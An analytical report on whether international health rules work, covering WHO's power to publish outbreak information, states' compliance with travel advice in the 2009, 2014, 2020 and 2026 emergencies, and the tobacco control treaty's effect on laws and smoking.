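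After SARS, the 2005 International Health Regulations gave WHO the power to use and share information about outbreaks without a government's cooperation. Article 9 lets WHO use unofficial reports. If the government refuses to cooperate, Article 10 lets WHO share the information with other states without its consent "when justified by the magnitude of the public health risk". Article 10 does not cover sharing it with the public.

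This power would probably have helped little in 2002, because the November warning was a vague report of influenza that gave WHO little to publish. By March 2003 WHO had better evidence, much of it from hospitals outside mainland China, and it issued alerts and travel advice without waiting for China's approval. It did so before it formally had the power, which governments wrote into the rules two years later.

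The power also covers only what WHO can find out for itself. In 2003 WHO knew about the outbreak but could not judge how fast the disease was spreading, because it had no access to the patients. The same happened in the first weeks of COVID-19. Outside sources are good at revealing an outbreak, but usually only the government has the details.

### Do unofficial sources publish sooner?

Unofficial sources can pressure a government only if they are likely to find an outbreak before the government does or at about the same time. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) examined 266 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. Nongovernmental sources were the first to report 103 of them (39%) to the public. The median time from the start of an outbreak to the first public report was 23 days in those cases, compared with 33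 days when a government source reported first.

That ten-day gap was not statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for region and for whether the outbreak came before or after SARS, nongovernmental reports were only about 5% faster, and the data were compatible with anything from 23% faster to 18% slower. Mondor and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small sample. They may be right, but the estimated difference is also small. The study also compares different outbreaks, so it can't show which source would have reported the same outbreak first.

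The clearer finding is that governments' delays in telling the public fell by about 6% a year over the period. Competition from unofficial sources may have contributed, but the researchers could not test that.

If outside sources matter, delays should be shorter where journalists and the public can speak freely. McAlarnen and colleagues tested this on 318 outbreaks from the same period. They modelled the chance that an outbreak would become public on any given day, using press freedom, internet use, health spending, mobile phone subscriptions and whether the disease also infects animals. Press freedom and internet use were most strongly linked to shorter delays. The expected delay in the model was more than a month for a country with no internet users and one day for a country where 75% of people were online.

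The predicted drop to one day should not be taken literally, because the model has no term for the year. Internet use grew almost everywhere between 1996 and 2009, while surveillance was improving for other reasons, so the estimated effect of the internet may include some of those other improvements. The results for health spending are perhaps more informative. Countries that spent more had slightly longer delays, if anything, which is hard to explain if money is the main obstacle.

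One study seems to show the opposite about freedom. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks...* (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013) matched 322 reports on bird flu and H1N1 that both ProMED and WHO had published between 2003 and 2009. ProMED published four days earlier on average. The odds that WHO published more than three days after ProMED were about ten times higher in countries with strong civil liberties than in countries with weak ones, though the confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 65.

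However, the study measures the time between ProMED's publication and WHO's, not the time since the outbreak began. If the press in a free country picks up an outbreak quickly, ProMED might publish on day 10 and WHO on day 18. In a heavily censored country, both might publish on day 40. The gap would be eight days in the free country and zero in the censored one, even though the censored country's outbreak stayed hidden for a month longer. Tsai and colleagues expected larger gaps in free countries for this reason, and they warn that a short gap may mean little where people cannot release information. So their result is compatible with a free press making reporting faster.

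### A model of the decision to report

Ge uses game theory to work out when WHO's authority to publish would change a government's decision. There are three players: the government of the affected country, WHO, and a group of powerful countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. They act in order:

1. An outbreak begins, and it is either severe or not. The government and WHO both know which, but the other countries don't.
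2. The government reports the outbreak or hides it.
3. WHO publishes the information or stays silent.
4. The other countries decide how much aid to send (*m*) and how strict a ban on trade and travel to impose (*b*), each on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a severe outbreak, the affected country loses 1 from the disease. Aid reduces that loss by *m* and bans add *b* to it, so the country's score is −(1 − *m*) − *b*. If WHO publicizes an outbreak that the government tried to hide, the government also loses a small amount, *ε*, in reputation.

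In the model, WHO wants to contain the disease, and aid and bans both help, so its score is −(1 − *m* − *b*). The score falls by a further *p* if WHO publishes against the government's wishes, because governments can retaliate by withholding cooperation. The model treats the 2005 reform as a reduction in *p*.

The other countries want to keep the disease out, and both aid and bans help them do so. But they also share in the affected country's losses, to a degree set by their integration with it, *α*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The costs of aid and bans rise with the square of their size, at rates set by *γ* for aid and *λ* for bans.

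Each extra unit of aid is worth 1 + *α* to the other countries, since it slows the spread and also reduces losses they share. An extra unit of bans is worth only 1 − *α*, since it slows the spread but hurts a partner. The other countries increase each measure until its extra cost equals its extra benefit. Once they know that the outbreak is severe, this gives:

*m* = (1 + *α*)/*γ* and *b* = (1 − *α*)/*λ*

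A well-integrated country therefore gets more aid and fewer bans. The table shows two cases with *γ* = 4 and *λ* = 2, so that aid is more expensive than bans, as Ge assumes. It leaves out some small fixed costs in the full model.

| | Weakly integrated (*α* = 0.2) | Well integrated (*α* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid, *m* | 1.2/4 = 0.3 | 1.6/4 = 0.4 |
| Bans, *b* | 0.8/2 = 0.4 | 0.4/2 = 0.2 |
| Score if the government reports | −0.7 − 0.4 = −1.1 | −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8 |
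| Score if it hides the outbreak and WHO stays silent | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| WHO publishes a hidden outbreak if *p* is below | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The well-integrated country gains by reporting and needs no pressure, but the weakly integrated country does better by hiding the outbreak as long as WHO stays silent. WHO gains *m* + *b*, or 0.7, by publishing, so it will publish if it would lose less than that by overriding the government. The government then gets the same aid and bans whether or not it reports, and reporting avoids the damage to its reputation. With these numbers, countries switch from hiding outbreaks to reporting them willingly at an *α* of one third.

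In the model, WHO's power means a country gains nothing by hiding an outbreak, but it doesn't make reporting attractive. Other countries are safer, while the weakly integrated country that reports is worse off, with a payoff of −1.1 instead of the −1.0 it would have had under the old rules.

The model also assumes that WHO always knows about a severe outbreak. Suppose it finds out only half the time. If the weakly integrated country hides the outbreak, it has an even chance of −1.0 or of −1.1 minus the reputational loss from getting caught, an average of −1.05 minus half that loss. Reporting still gives −1.1. The government will now hide the outbreak unless the reputational loss exceeds 0.1, the same amount it loses by reporting. The authority to publish is therefore much less useful to a body that often fails to find out what is happening.

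### Making reporting less costly

In the model, more aid or lighter bans can also get a government to report. Its score for reporting is −1 + *m* − *b*, where *m* is the value of aid and *b* is the harm from bans, so it will report willingly whenever aid helps it more than bans hurt it. The weakly integrated country would need no threat from WHO if aid rose from 0.3 to above 0.4, or if bans fell from 0.4 to below 0.3.

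In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) studied reports of meningitis to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. They conclude that incentives affect reporting and that subsidised vaccines for countries that report could encourage it. In their view, money for surveillance cannot by itself outweigh the trade and tourism a country stands to lose.

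Reducing bans is harder, because WHO has to warn countries about an outbreak, and its warning may lead them to close their borders, which is what the affected government feared. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022) point to this problem in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* when explaining why the IHR failed to achieve their goals during COVID-19.

*Scared to Share* takes this worry further and argues that fighting pandemics requires secrecy rather than transparency. A government might tell WHO more if it trusted WHO to keep the information private. In terms of Ge's model, a confidential report could bring aid without bans. But other countries would have no chance to prepare, and some would need to know about the outbreak before they agreed to send aid. The IHR combine the two approaches, starting with confidentiality and keeping Article 10 as a fallback. This order seems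 sensible because it gives governments a reason to report early.

### Did the authority to publish work?

Under Ge's model, the 2005 reform should have increased reporting mainly among weakly integrated states, because the others were already willing to report. To test this, Ge counted WHO's Disease Outbreak News bulletins on 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, leaving out the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. Ge measured political integration by how closely a country's votes in the United Nations General Assembly matched those of the United States.

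After 2005, the number of bulletins rose more for countries politically distant from the United States than for countries close to it. The direction of this effect was the same in every version of Ge's analysis, but its size depends heavily on the statistical method, so the estimates are weak evidence of how large it is. Suppose two countries each had one bulletin a year before the reform and are one standard deviation apart in their distance from the United States. If the closer country stayed at one, the more distant one would rise to about 1.15 in the simplest version and to almost 1.8 in the version that allows each country its own curved trend over time.

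Three further results support Ge's explanation:

- The increase appeared for countries distant from the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, but not for those distant from China or Russia.
- It was larger for diseases that WHO's travel guide lists as a risk to travellers, which are the ones most likely to lead to border restrictions.
- During COVID-19, countries imposed more travel bans on countries that were politically distant from them.

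However, bulletins are a poor measure of cooperation. WHO decides what to publish, and a government that reports two months late adds as much to the count as one that reports the next day, so the result doesn't show that any government reported sooner. Ge tried to separate the governments' behaviour from WHO's by reading all 2,874 bulletins and removing those with no sign of government cooperation, and the pattern held. But the test for cooperation was loose. A bulletin passed if it covered three or more countries or mentioned WHO supporting local authorities. A bulletin about a government that admitted to an outbreak only after WHO confronted it would also have passed.

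The change is also hard to attribute specifically to WHO's authority to publish, because the same reform required states to report many more kinds of events and gave the Director-General the power to declare an emergency. Ge considers the authority to publish the key element, because WHO has so little money to reward or punish anyone, but the data cannot separate its effect from those of the other changes. Ge also used access to basic sanitation and the number of hospital beds to check whether growing capacity could explain the result, but neither indicates much about whether a country can detect a new disease.

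Ge dates the reform to 2005, two years before it took legal effect, partly because WHO had already shown during SARS that it would publish without governments' consent. But if governments learned this from SARS, their behavior should have begun to change in 2003, and Ge finds no change before 2005.

The share of bulletins with no sign of government cooperation fell sharply after 2005. This could mean that the threat worked and WHO rarely had to carry it out, or that WHO was reluctant to use its new power. Kluberg and colleagues found that WHO generally still waited for governments to agree before publishing. If WHO never carries out the threat, it will eventually stop working, and the number of bulletins doesn't show how close WHO is to that point.

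Worsnop found that countries more exposed to trade barriers report later, while in Ge's model closer economic integration makes a country more willing to report. Both can be right, because exposure and integration are different things. If a small country sells most of its fish to one large market, a ban would hurt it badly but would barely affect the buyer. Integration in Ge's sense means that a ban would hurt both sides, which makes the other side less likely to impose one. However, Ge's results for economic ties are mixed, and only political distance clearly fits the model.

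The authority to publish probably made some reluctant governments more forthcoming, but the evidence is too weak to show how many or by how much. If Ge is right, it also creates a political problem, because Western countries and their allies get earlier warning of outbreaks elsewhere and give up little, while governments outside that group face the harshest bans. Ge suggests that those governments accepted the reform because they wanted warnings from others and because leaving WHO would have done them too much harm. When negotiations on the IHR reopened after COVID-19, the United States proposed strengthening WHO's power to share information, while some African governments worried about their sovereignty and the border restrictions that could follow.

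## Do states follow WHO's advice in an emergency?

Most states followed WHO's advice on trade and travel in 2009 and 2014, but none did in 2020. When WHO declares an international health emergency, it nearly always advises other countries to keep their borders open. About a quarter of states restricted trade or travel anyway during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and about a quarter did so during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. By the end of March 2020, every state party to the International Health Regulations (IHR) had restricted travel because of COVID-19.

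### What a declaration asks of states

The Director-General can declare an emergency if an event is extraordinary, threatens other states through the spread of disease, and may need a coordinated international response. For other countries, the temporary recommendations that follow are mainly about borders.

Worsnop and colleagues found only one case since 2005 in which WHO recommended a border measure other than screening travellers as they leave an affected country. That was in 2014, when it advised states that were exporting polio to stop travellers from leaving without proof of vaccination. The 2024 amendments lean further towards openness. WHO must now consider the need to keep health workers travelling and medical supplies moving (Bates, Moon and colleagues, 2026, *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*).

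Article 43 of the IHR sets the conditions for going further than WHO advises:

- The measure must rest on scientific principles, the available evidence and WHO's guidance.
- It must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than a reasonable alternative that would protect health equally well.
- If it refuses people or goods entry or departure, or delays them for more than 24 hours, the state must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours.
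- The state must review the measure within three months.

A government that closes its border against WHO's advice may still be complying with the International Health Regulations if it had good evidence and explained itself on time. Outsiders usually cannot check this because the correspondence between states and WHO is not public, so Worsnop and colleagues count restrictions that contradict WHO's advice rather than breaches of the regulations.

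### The 2009 and 2014 emergencies

*Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) reports that 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers on countries with H1N1 influenza in 2009. Many banned pork, although it could not spread the virus. Earlier research that Worsnop cites found that domestic political incentives drove some of these governments to ignore WHO. In general, governments want fewer barriers, because countries that expect them are slower to report outbreaks. But once an outbreak begins, a government may face more pressure from its own public than from WHO. A pork ban fits this explanation well, since it does nothing for health but shows voters that the government is acting.

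Those governments faced few consequences for the barriers. Most of the pork bans targeted the United States, which warned countries to lift them but, as far as Worsnop could find, punished nobody. Some governments publicly claimed that their bans were permitted exceptions, so they apparently still wanted to look compliant. Worsnop and colleagues found no such official statements in 2020.

In 2014, more than 40 states restricted travel from countries where Ebola was spreading. Only two did so before WHO declared an emergency that August, more than four months after the outbreak became public. Almost half acted within about two weeks of the declaration. The outbreak had already reached crisis levels by then, and the pattern held after Worsnop accounted for its severity and for media attention. This is fairly good evidence that the declaration itself prompted some of the restrictions.

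The other three-quarters of states imposed no barrier, as WHO advised, but Worsnop acknowledges that some may never have considered one. A country with few visitors from West Africa, for example, had little reason to keep them out. The record from 2009 and 2014 therefore shows high compliance with WHO's advice, but not how much of that compliance the advice caused.

### The rush to restrict travel in 2020

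Worsnop and colleagues tested whether the same thing happened with COVID-19. They started with a WHO database of governments' responses and recorded the date of each state's first border restriction. They counted entry, exit and visa restrictions, suspended flights or ships, closed land borders and quarantines, but not travel warnings or health screening. Because quarantine delays travellers without turning them away, they also ran the analysis without quarantines.

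They checked the dates against government statements and news reports. They excluded Nicaragua, for which they found no source, and the countries in Europe's Schengen area, which restricted travel together rather than deciding independently.

| Date in 2020 | Share of states that had restricted travel |
|---|---|
| Before the emergency declaration of 30 January | 14% |
| 7 February | Almost 50% |
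| End of February | Under 60% |
| End of March | 100% |

About a third of all states imposed their first restrictions in the eight days after the declaration, and only about a tenth did so in the following three weeks. The number doing so rose again after 11 March, when WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic.

To separate the effect of WHO's announcements from the effect of the outbreak, Worsnop and colleagues compared the three days after each announcement with the rest of the period. They adjusted for new cases worldwide, changes in news coverage and other major events, such as the lockdown of Wuhan and the surge of cases in Italy and Iran. The two announcements were still associated with the largest numbers of first restrictions, and adding a time trend did not change the findings. Several governments, including those of Argentina, Jamaica, Japan and the United States, attributed their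 restrictions to one of WHO's announcements.

However, WHO made its announcements because the outbreak was getting worse, and governments could see that for themselves. Worldwide case counts only partly reflect how serious the outbreak looked to each government. In February most cases were in China, so the total was a poor measure of how threatened a government in South America felt.

States also copy each other. The United States announced a ban on travellers from most of Europe on the same day that WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, but the study's list of other major events omits the ban. Some of the restrictions that followed may have been responses to it. A government that cites WHO may also be justifying something it had already decided to do. The 2014 evidence is more convincing on this point, because months passed between the news of that outbreak and the declaration.

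### Why a warning can defeat the advice

Worsnop and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing coordination problems from cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, everyone wants the same result and lacks only the information needed to reach it. For example, two countries trying to trace an infected traveller's contacts have every reason to call each other once they know whom to call. In a cooperation problem, everyone would be better off if all kept to an agreement, but some can gain by breaking it, and more information does not change that.

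The IHR treat border restrictions as a coordination problem. WHO tells governments how serious the outbreak is and which measures make sense, and expects them to act accordingly. This is enough for some governments, but for others the warning itself makes a ban more politically rewarding.

Suppose a government would lose 2 points in trade and goodwill by imposing a travel ban. While few people have heard of the outbreak, a ban would gain it only 1 point in public approval, so the government doesn't impose one. WHO then declares an emergency, the outbreak leads the news, and the political gain from a ban rises to 4. WHO's advice that bans do little good might lower the gain to 3, but that is still more than the loss. To change the decision, somebody would have to raise the loss above 3 or offer the government a reward for not imposing a ban.

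A declaration can also make it legally easier for a government to impose a ban. The legal researcher Reza Khabook notes in *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that during COVID-19, governments routinely cited WHO's declaration in emergency decrees, and courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful.

WHO has one way to discourage states from imposing measures it did not recommend, which is to publicise which states do so. It has had the authority to do this since 2005. Worsnop found that WHO did not use this authority in 2009 or 2014, and thinks this is because it depends on members for money and cooperation. The states hit by restrictions also rarely retaliate.

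An organisation that can only inform should therefore expect its most serious warnings to prompt the reactions it advises against, unless it arranges some penalty or reward beforehand.

### Was the advice wrong?

This explanation assumes that border restrictions do more harm than good. If some restrictions work, a government that ignores WHO's advice may be making a better decision.

There is a reasonable case that some travel restrictions helped against COVID-19. Bates and colleagues cite a review which found that travel bans and border screening delayed the start of an epidemic by one to three weeks, depending on when governments introduced them, though the quality of the underlying studies varied widely. If cases double every five days, a country whose epidemic starts two weeks later has about one-seventh as many cases on any given day of the early growth, which gives hospitals time to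 prepare. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and, with the help of quarantine and lockdowns, had few deaths until vaccines were widely available.

WHO partly accepted this argument. On 11 February 2020 it repeated its advice against restrictions but added that they might have a public health rationale early in an outbreak, because they could give unaffected countries time to prepare. It said states should keep such measures short and review them regularly. The states that first restricted travel in March were therefore departing from advice that WHO had already softened. This makes the universal disregard of WHO's advice in 2020 weaker evidence that states ignore good advice than it first appears.

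The case for restrictions is weaker for Ebola, because people with the disease become infectious only once they have symptoms, which makes them easier to find. During the 2014 outbreak, the EPIcx lab, which models epidemics, estimated that restrictions had cut air traffic with the affected countries by more than 70% for several African countries and by about 40% for Europe. It predicted that these cuts would delay Ebola's arrival in Europe by only one or two weeks. Restrictions can also keep out the health workers and supplies needed to end an outbreak at its source.

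A restriction that protects the country imposing it can still create a cooperation problem, because it can leave the world worse off by weakening the response elsewhere or making the next government slower to report an outbreak. A government should also explain its ban, even if the ban has benefits. WHO reported on 7 February 2020 that two-thirds of countries had not officially notified it of their measures, although doing so would have taken almost no effort.

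### The 2026 Ebola emergency

The first new emergency under the amended IHR began in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) where armed groups operate. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, which is a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus and has no approved vaccine or treatment.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May | WHO receives reports of unusual illness and deaths in Ituri, including among health workers. |
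| 14 May | The DRC's national laboratory tests 13 blood samples. |
| 15 May | Eight of the samples test positive for Bundibugyo virus. The DRC and Uganda declare outbreaks. |
| 17 May | The Director-General declares an international health emergency. |
| 18 May | The United States announces an entry ban. |
| 19 May | WHO's emergency committee meets and agrees with the declaration. |
| 22 May | WHO issues temporary recommendations. |
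| 30 May | The Director-General asks states to reconsider their travel restrictions. |

*Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak and Cross-Border Response* (2026) describes the steps up to the declaration. The virus had been spreading for weeks before anyone identified it. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that early tests had looked for a more common type of Ebola, so the delay seems to have been mainly a failure of capacity. The government announced the outbreak on the day the laboratory had its result. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General thanked both governments for their "frankness". By then the DRC had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths.

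WHO declared the emergency 12 days after the first reports reached it, compared with 30 days for COVID-19. According to a WHO press briefing (2026), this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The Director-General consulted the two countries' health ministers before the declaration, and judged that the outbreak did not meet the test for the new, higher level of "pandemic emergency".

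On the day of the declaration, WHO advised every country against closing its borders or restricting travel and trade. It said such measures had "no basis in science", which is hard to reconcile with what it had accepted in February 2020. It also argued that closing land borders pushes people towards unofficial crossings with no health checks. WHO's formal recommendations, in *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), were more measured. WHO did not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry "at the time". It asked the DRC and Uganda to screen departing travellers and stop infected people and their contacts from travelling abroad. It asked all states to report any traffic restrictions and, every three months, how they were carrying out the advice.

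Most of the recommendations were for the two affected countries, and the results there differed greatly. In Uganda, health workers finished monitoring all 836 contacts they had identified, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026). The country's outbreak ended on 27 August after 20 confirmed cases. In the DRC, amid fighting and displacement, health workers were following up just over 80% of contacts in the two worst-hit provinces in early July. By 24 November the country had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). Uganda's outbreak was much smaller from the start, so the comparison does not show how much the advice helped. But fighting can prevent a state from carrying out advice it accepts.

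Many other states ignored the advice on borders. The United States, which had left WHO in January, was the first to impose a ban. It barred non-citizens who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan (Reuters, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026). Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry on 19 May, and Canada announced a 90-day ban a week later. *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, as saying that 15 countries had imposed some form of travel restriction by 28 May. South Sudan, one of the countries covered by the US ban, had recorded no cases by then.

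Fifteen countries are about 8% of the parties to the IHR, far below the quarter that restricted travel or trade in 2009 and 2014, but that was the count after only 11 days. Restrictions kept spreading after the Director-General's request on 30 May. The National's *Ebola virus* (2026) reported a ban by the United Arab Emirates in early June, and Egypt Independent's *Due to Ebola, Saudi Arabia suspends travel and entry from 3 countries* (2026) reported one by Saudi Arabia later that month. In July the United States barred even its own citizens in the DRC from taking commercial flights home until they had spent 21 days in a third country.

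The timing fits Worsnop's argument that declarations prompt restrictions, but only weakly supports it. The public had learned of the outbreak only two days before WHO declared the emergency, so the first bans could equally have been responses to the news.

The European Union did follow the advice. On 9 June the US government urged European countries to impose restrictions before travellers gathered for the football World Cup, and the European Commission replied that there was no evidence restrictions were needed. But other countries' bans still affected those that kept their borders open. The Dutch airline KLM cancelled its flights to Uganda because some countries would not admit crew members who had recently been there.

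Some of the states that went against WHO's advice were close to the outbreak and at greater risk. PBS's *Uganda closes its border with Congo* describes one closure. That border runs for several hundred miles and has many unofficial footpaths, so WHO's warning about unmonitored crossings applied directly. Bernama's *Who Chief Urges Countries To Reconsider Ebola Travel Restrictions* (2026) reports that Rwanda barred foreigners who had been in the DRC in the previous 30 days.

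In October, Uganda stopped letting travellers from the DRC transit to other countries. As Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) explains, two people had done so and then tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria. The restriction was at least a response to a known route of spread. By late November, WHO had also changed its advice and recommended targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed.

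Other restrictions are harder to defend. Kenya reported its first imported case on 6 October and had no new cases after 19 October, but Saudi Arabia restricted travel from Kenya. In Xinhua's *Le CDC Afrique appelle à éviter les restrictions unilatérales de voyage* (2026), an Africa CDC official warned that such bans discourage countries from reporting openly.

In early December, Kuwait barred foreigners who had recently been in the DRC, South Sudan or Uganda (Al Amir, 2026, *Kuwait bans travellers from three Ebola-affected countries*). The United States had named the same three countries in May. By December, Uganda's outbreak had been over for three months, and WHO's November bulletin, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), listed the DRC, Kenya and Nigeria.

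## Did the tobacco treaty change laws or smoking?

The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) probably led some governments to pass tobacco laws that they would otherwise have passed later or not at all, especially smoking bans and picture warnings on cigarette packs. Researchers disagree about whether it reduced smoking. The largest test of its effect on global cigarette consumption found no effect, but the test was not sensitive enough to detect one of realistic size.

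Cooperation should be easier on tobacco control than on outbreak reporting. Governments have years to act, and a country's tobacco law mostly benefits its own citizens, whatever its neighbours do. But a wealthy industry opposes most of these laws.

### What the treaty requires

By 2025, 182 countries and the European Union had joined the treaty, according to Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) in *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping*. At the end of 2019, the United States, Argentina, Switzerland, Cuba and Morocco had signed it but not ratified it, and Indonesia had not signed. The United States is the third largest consumer of cigarettes and Indonesia the fifth, in the ranking used by Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*.

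The table shows the main duties and is based largely on *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021). Deadlines run from the date the treaty takes effect for each party.

| Article | What a party must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | Protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests | None |
| 6 | Use tax and, where appropriate, price policies to help reduce smoking | None |
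| 8 | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | Five years, set by guidelines the parties adopted later |
| 11 | Put large, clear, rotating health warnings on packs | Three years |
| 13 | Ban tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, or restrict them if the constitution rules out a ban | Five years |
| 14 | Help people to stop smoking | None |

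Some of these duties are much more precise than others. Under Article 11, warnings "shall" cover at least 30% of the main faces of a pack and "should" cover at least 50%, so anyone can check a government's compliance by measuring a pack. Tax rises are widely considered the most effective way to reduce smoking, but neither Article 6 nor its guidelines set a tax rate. A government with a very low cigarette tax can therefore claim to have a tax policy, and that claim is hard to dispute.

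Parties are supposed to report on their own progress every two years, but nobody penalises those that don't. According to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025), 129 of the 183 parties (70%) sent a report in 2025. China, the world's largest consumer of cigarettes, was not among them.

WHO also scores countries itself, using a package of six measures that it introduced in 2008 under the name MPOWER:

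- **M**onitoring tobacco use
- **P**rotecting people from smoke
- **O**ffering help to quit
- **W**arning about the dangers
- **E**nforcing advertising bans
- **R**aising taxes

The standards for the top score are stricter than the treaty's text. For example, taxes must make up at least 75% of the price of the most popular cigarettes, and smoking bans must cover every type of public place, including bars. Warnings must include pictures and cover an average of half the front and back of the pack.

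### How many countries have these policies

By 2025, 155 countries had at least one of the six MPOWER tobacco-control measures at the top level, according to the UN's *WHO / Global Tobacco Epidemic Report*. Those policies covered 6.1 billion people, up from 1 billion in 2007. Only four countries had all six measures at that level, and seven more had five (WHO summary, 2025). Global Issues' *Global Tobacco Control Efforts Protect up to 6.1 Billion People* (2025) reports that 51 had at least three. Forty countries had none at that level, and more than 30 still allowed the sale of cigarettes without health warnings, according to PAHO's *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people*.

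Picture warnings have spread the furthest. *Tobacco Control Efforts Protect 6.1 Billion People, But Over 1 Billion Still at Risk*, from the Ethiopian news agency ENA, reports that the number of countries requiring them rose from 9 in 2007 to 110 in 2025, and that 25 countries also required plain packaging. By contrast, 110 countries had run no public campaigns since 2022.

For most other measures, the most useful comparison goes back to the late 1990s. Hiilamo and Glantz reconstructed the laws of that period from documents that tobacco companies had compiled for their own use, then compared them with WHO's data for 2018 and 2019. The last column of the table shows what parties themselves reported in 2018 for the whole treaty article that covers each measure.

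| Policy | Countries with it, 1997–1999 | Countries with it, 2018–2019 | Parties' own reports, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes at least 75% of price | 13% | 20% | 64% |
| No smoking in indoor offices | 7% | 45% | 88% |
| No smoking in pubs | 0% | 40% | 88% |
| Large picture warnings | 0% | 58% | 77% |
| No tobacco sponsorship | 11% | 30% | 61% |
| No advertising where tobacco is sold | 12% | 51% | 61% |

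The self-reported figures are higher in every row, partly because the measures differ. A party can truthfully report having a tobacco tax even if the tax is less than 75% of the price. But Hiilamo and Glantz think the self-reports look inflated, especially for taxes, and other researchers have also found discrepancies in them. WHO checks its own data through its regional and country offices and does not depend on governments to fill in a form.

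The 2025 self-reports show that many parties were still changing their tobacco policies. About 90% of those reporting said they had comprehensive tobacco laws. Almost half described a significant recent change on taxes, about a third each on smoke-free places and packaging, and a quarter on advertising. Some of the tax changes were cuts. New Zealand halved its tax on heated tobacco, Georgia halved its tax on snuff, and Sweden cut its tax on snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip, by 20%.

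### Did joining the treaty lead to the laws?

Tobacco laws could have spread without a treaty, because evidence of the harm from smoking was accumulating and governments copy each other. To look for the treaty's own effect, Hiilamo and Glantz tested whether countries that had been parties to it for longer were more likely to have each policy by 2019. They adjusted for national income, state fragility, and whether the country already had some restrictions in 1997.

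Each extra year as a party to the treaty was associated with 17% higher odds of requiring large picture warnings and 13% higher odds of banning smoking in pubs or in offices. If a country has a 50% chance of requiring picture warnings, a similar country that joined five years earlier has about a 69% chance. The estimates for advertising bans were also positive but not statistically significant. More years as a party were associated with lower odds of high taxes, though chance could explain that result.

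The pattern fits the treaty's wording quite well. Governments adopted the policies that had a definite standard and a deadline more often than they adopted the tax policy, which had neither. However, taxes differ from warnings in other ways. Finance ministries usually set them, and Hiilamo and Glantz note that those ministries tend to have closer contacts with the tobacco industry than health ministries do.

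Governments that were keen on tobacco control may have joined the treaty early, which would produce the same results even if the treaty had no effect. Except for taxes, having partial restrictions in 1997 did not clearly predict having the full policy in 2019, so a simple split between keen and reluctant countries probably doesn't fully explain the results. But a government could have become more or less keen between 1997 and the year it ratified.

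*Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) compares countries that joined the treaty with countries that stayed out. It counts how many of five policies each of 126 countries had at WHO's top level, leaving out monitoring because it does not directly discourage smoking. Between 2007 and 2014, the 116 parties went from 31 such policies to 127, a gain of 0.83 per country. The ten non-parties went from none to four, a gain of 0.4 per country, which is about 0.43 less than the parties gained.

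The comparison group has only ten countries, and it is an unusual mix that includes both the United States and Haiti. National scores can also miss strong state or provincial laws. Still, this comparison and the analysis by Hiilamo and Glantz both suggest that the treaty sped up lawmaking, but not dramatically.

### The search for an effect on global smoking

More laws don't necessarily mean less smoking. Hagen and colleagues credit the treaty with 118 million fewer tobacco users, but consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, long before the treaty. To measure the treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate how much people would have smoked without it.

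Hoffman and colleagues used data on cigarettes smoked per adult in 71 countries from 1970 to 2015. These countries account for more than 95% of the world's cigarettes and 85% of its population. They built the dataset from national figures on production, trade and sales because existing global estimates had smoothed out the sudden changes they needed to detect.

Hoffman and colleagues mainly used interrupted time series analysis, which extends the trend from before an event and checks whether later data depart from it. If road deaths in a town fell by ten a year for two decades, then by fifteen a year after a new speed limit, the break would suggest that the limit helped. The researchers looked for a break after 2003, when the World Health Assembly adopted the treaty. They measured the yearly change in consumption, so if the treaty had worked, consumption would have fallen faster after that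 year.

The study found no significant change in the trend in cigarette consumption after 2003. It estimated that the decline slowed by about 24 cigarettes per adult a year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 49 cigarettes slower to 1 cigarette faster.

For the second method, a forecast, the researchers used data up to 2003 to estimate how cigarette consumption was related to each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development. They then used the same factors to predict consumption after 2003, assuming the relationship would have stayed the same without the treaty. By 2008, the average adult worldwide was smoking about 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast. That was well within the margin of error, since only a gap of more than 364 cigarettes would have fallen outside the 95% range.

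Hoffman and colleagues then moved the starting date to 1999, when negotiations began, and separately to the year the treaty became binding on each country. Neither change altered the result. They also ran 42 other checks.

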